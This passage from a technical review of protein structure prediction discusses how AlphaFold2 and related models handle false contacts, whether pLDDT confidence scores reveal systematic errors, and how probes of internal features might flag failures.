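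These results partly fill the gap in distogram tests on badly predicted proteins, but they do not cover folded proteins whose fold AlphaFold2 gets wrong. They also show why it helps to locate a fault before repairing it, since retraining the trunk would not let the structure module output an ensemble.

### How many false contacts a reconstruction tolerates

When the contact map was a separate product, researchers could damage a correct map by a known amount and see what structure a folding program built from it. Vassura, Di Lena and colleagues did this for 1,716 proteins in *Blurring contact maps of thousands of proteins* (2011), counting alpha carbons within 12 Å as contacts. The average RMSD reached about 5 Å, their limit for a successful reconstruction, when they turned either half of the true contacts into non-contacts or just 1% of the non-contacts into contacts.

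Proteins have many more non-contacts than contacts, so these percentages exaggerate the difference. Vassura and colleagues estimate that 1% of the non-contacts is about as many pairs as 20% of the contacts. On that estimate, a false contact does about two and a half times as much damage as a missing one. Their example, trypsin, has 3,595 contacts and 21,158 non-contacts, which would make the ratio more than eight.

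*Optimal contact definition for reconstruction of Contact Maps* (Duarte, Sathyapriya and colleagues, 2010) reports the same asymmetry with a different program. The program built reasonable structures from as few as 40% of the true contacts, but adding 2% random false contacts severely damaged the result. The other contacts often imply a missing one, whereas a false contact pulls together parts of the chain that should be far apart, as in the rectangle.

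The number of errors in a representation is a poor guide to how much they degrade the predicted structure. *StructureDistiller* (Bittrich, Schroeder and Labudde, 2019) started from 30% of the true contacts in each of 30 proteins and added or removed one contact at a time. Adding a contact lowered the RMSD by only about 0.02 Å on average, but a small number of contacts mattered much more. Contacts between residues more than 23 positions apart in the sequence tended to be more useful. Two trunks with the same contact precision could therefore lead to structures of very different quality.

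Vassura and colleagues also tried to remove false contacts before building the structure. They discarded any contact whose residues shared fewer than ten neighbours, and any non-contact whose residues shared more than 18. This improved reconstructions of medium-sized and long proteins with up to 10% random errors. Duarte and colleagues object that a real contact predictor's errors would not be random, so the filter might not work as well on them.

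Their objection applies especially to systematic errors. If a network recalls the wrong fold and encodes all of its contacts, each false contact has many false neighbours that support it, so the filter keeps them all. Duarte and colleagues report that contact maps copied from related proteins, which also contain non-random errors, still led to good structures in the 2008 CASP contest. A folding program can therefore tolerate errors that are consistent with one another, but it will build the related protein's shape, which is a good prediction only if the two proteins fold alike.

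These figures come from fixed decoders, so they do not measure the tolerance of AlphaFold2's structure module. The patching and steering experiments are more relevant, because the predicted structure often followed false contacts inserted into the trunk. The structure module evidently does not correct every false contact, even when the rest of the protein still supports the original shape. To measure its tolerance properly, one could insert more and more false long-range contacts into the last block's pair vectors and record when the fold changes.

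### Whether confidence scores reveal the error

AlphaFold2 calculates its confidence score, pLDDT, from the same internal states that determine the coordinates, so errors in those states may also affect the score. In training, the network's pLDDT module learned which states tended to accompany inaccurate structures. If the trunk encodes a wrong fold the same way it encodes a right one, the score isn't based on any independent evidence that could reveal the error.

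Confident predictions contain more error than the protein's flexibility would explain. *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses* compares very high-confidence predictions with experimental structures, and compares pairs of crystal structures in which the same protein had packed differently. The predictions differed from experiment about twice as much as the crystal structures differed from each other. AlphaFold2 also doesn't account for ligands, ions or chemical modifications, so its confident predictions could be wrong for a whole class of proteins whose shape depends on them.

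Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *3D-equivariant graph neural networks for protein model quality assessment*, tested pLDDT on AlphaFold2's structures of 56 proteins from families outside their own training data and found that it tended to overestimate accuracy. Jumper and colleagues had found no bias, and 56 proteins is a small sample, so the size of the bias remains uncertain. Chen and colleagues also point out that some apparent overestimates could be errors in the experimental structures.

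EnQA-MSA is a separate network trained to estimate accuracy from the predicted structure, the sequence and pLDDT itself. Its average error for a whole protein was 0.039 on the lDDT scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.080 for pLDDT, and its correlation with true accuracy was 0.90 rather than 0.84. The error halved while the correlation rose only modestly, which suggests that much of the gain came from removing a shared bias. EnQA-MSA is not an independent check because pLDDT was its most important input, so an error that pLDDT misses entirely could mislead it too.

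Disagreement between the distogram and the structure may also be a warning sign. Chen and colleagues used it in a different version of their network, which scored structures from other prediction programs by comparing the distance between each pair of residues with AlphaFold2's distogram. This version outperformed its competitors on most measures. But the version that beat pLDDT on AlphaFold2's own structures did not use the distogram, so the results do not show whether disagreement between AlphaFold2's distogram and its own structure predicts its errors.

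Such a disagreement could reveal a good module with a poor output, as for disordered proteins. It would not reveal a false contact that the structure module had followed. In the folded rectangle, the encoded and final distances between A and C are both 6 Å, so they agree.

*Response to Forker et al* describes an AlphaFold error that was hard to detect. AlphaFold had predicted how a short piece of the protein RAD18 binds to another protein, MAGE-A4, but a later experimental structure showed the piece in a different orientation. The researchers who had used the prediction suspect that orientation may barely affect PAE for small, hydrophobic interfaces like this one. Their laboratory tests also missed the error, because they supported the regions and specific residues that the prediction had correctly identified as involved in binding, but did not test the orientation.

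### Internal features as predictors of failure

If the confidence score misses an error, other information inside the network might still reveal it. Liu and colleagues used their dictionary features from ESMFold's trunk to predict both pLDDT and true lDDT for 70,859 residues in 452 proteins.

| Trunk block | R² for pLDDT | R² for true lDDT |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Last | 0.84 | 0.60 |

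The features therefore predict ESMFold's confidence considerably better than its accuracy. At the last block, they leave 40% of the variation in accuracy unexplained. It is unclear whether they improve on pLDDT as a warning of errors. A direct test would compare how well pLDDT predicts accuracy with and without the features, using the same residues.

Features for buried cores, buried strands and long-range contacts tend to appear where the prediction is accurate, while those for exposed, flexible or terminal regions tend to appear where it is inaccurate. A probe could therefore do well just by learning that cores are usually easier to predict than exposed or flexible regions. It would then rate a confidently encoded but false core as accurate, and so miss the kind of systematic error that matters most here.

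Probes trained on laboratory results may find errors that the network's own training did not penalise. *bish-bash-fold* (ICML 2026) used sparse autoencoders on the modules that generate coordinates in AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-2. Linear probes on the autoencoders' features predicted the experimental outcomes of designed proteins more accurately than pLDDT did. These outcomes included whether cells produced the protein, whether it dissolved, whether it stayed as single molecules, and a spectroscopic measurement of its folding.

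The result is encouraging because designed proteins lack the evolutionary relatives these systems normally rely on. But the comparison favours the probes, which were trained on laboratory outcomes, while pLDDT was not. A protein can also be insoluble even if its predicted structure is right. A fairer comparison would train one predictor on pLDDT and simple properties of the sequence, and another on those inputs plus the internal features. The features came from the coordinate-generating modules, so the study does not show whether the trunk contains the same warning signs.

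### Acting on a systematic fault

An apparent systematic fault can come from the labels used to detect it, so researchers should check those first. Jedryszek and colleagues scored the same kind of helix probe against two sets of labels. Its F1 score was 0.85 with labels calculated for every residue from predicted structures, but only 0.41 with a curated database that leaves most residues unlabelled. About 90% of the apparent false positives in the database comparison were helices that the database had not recorded. Anyone relying on the database alone would have wrongly concluded that Boltz-1 systematically represents helices where there are none.

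If the fault is real, the next step is to find out which inputs it affects. A fault in shortened isoforms, for instance, might depend on how much of a domain is missing or on whether the missing part came from the core. Researchers can vary these properties one at a time to find where the encoded contacts become wrong. They should also test many inputs just outside the suspected class, because even if the encoded contacts are right for all of 30 such proteins, the true failure rate could still be nearly 10% (at 95% confidence).

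Researchers then need to compare the final structures in the affected class with experiment, because the structure module may compensate for the fault or not use the faulty quantity. The experiment has to be sensitive to the suspected error. SAXS measures overall size, so it would be a good test for a structure that is 10% too large but a poor one for a peptide bound the wrong way round, which hardly changes the overall spread of distances.

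Rathkopf argues that discovering an error in an opaque generative model does not lead directly to a more reliable model, because nobody can trace the error to a particular operation. AlphaFold2 allows coarser tracing, because comparing its distogram with experiment can indicate whether the trunk or the structure module needs retraining.

If researchers retrain only the trunk, the old structure module may keep compensating for an error that no longer exists, as when the decoder shrank the correct rectangle by 9%. Retraining both together and testing them again on ordinary proteins is safer. The new training data should not include the old model's confident predictions for the affected class, since the new model would learn the same error from them.

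Most users cannot retrain AlphaFold2, but they can flag the affected predictions. For example, a database could attach a warning to every isoform that lacks part of a compact domain, whatever its pLDDT. This rule would use only the sequence and the domain's known boundaries, so it wouldn't depend on the internal states that produced the error.
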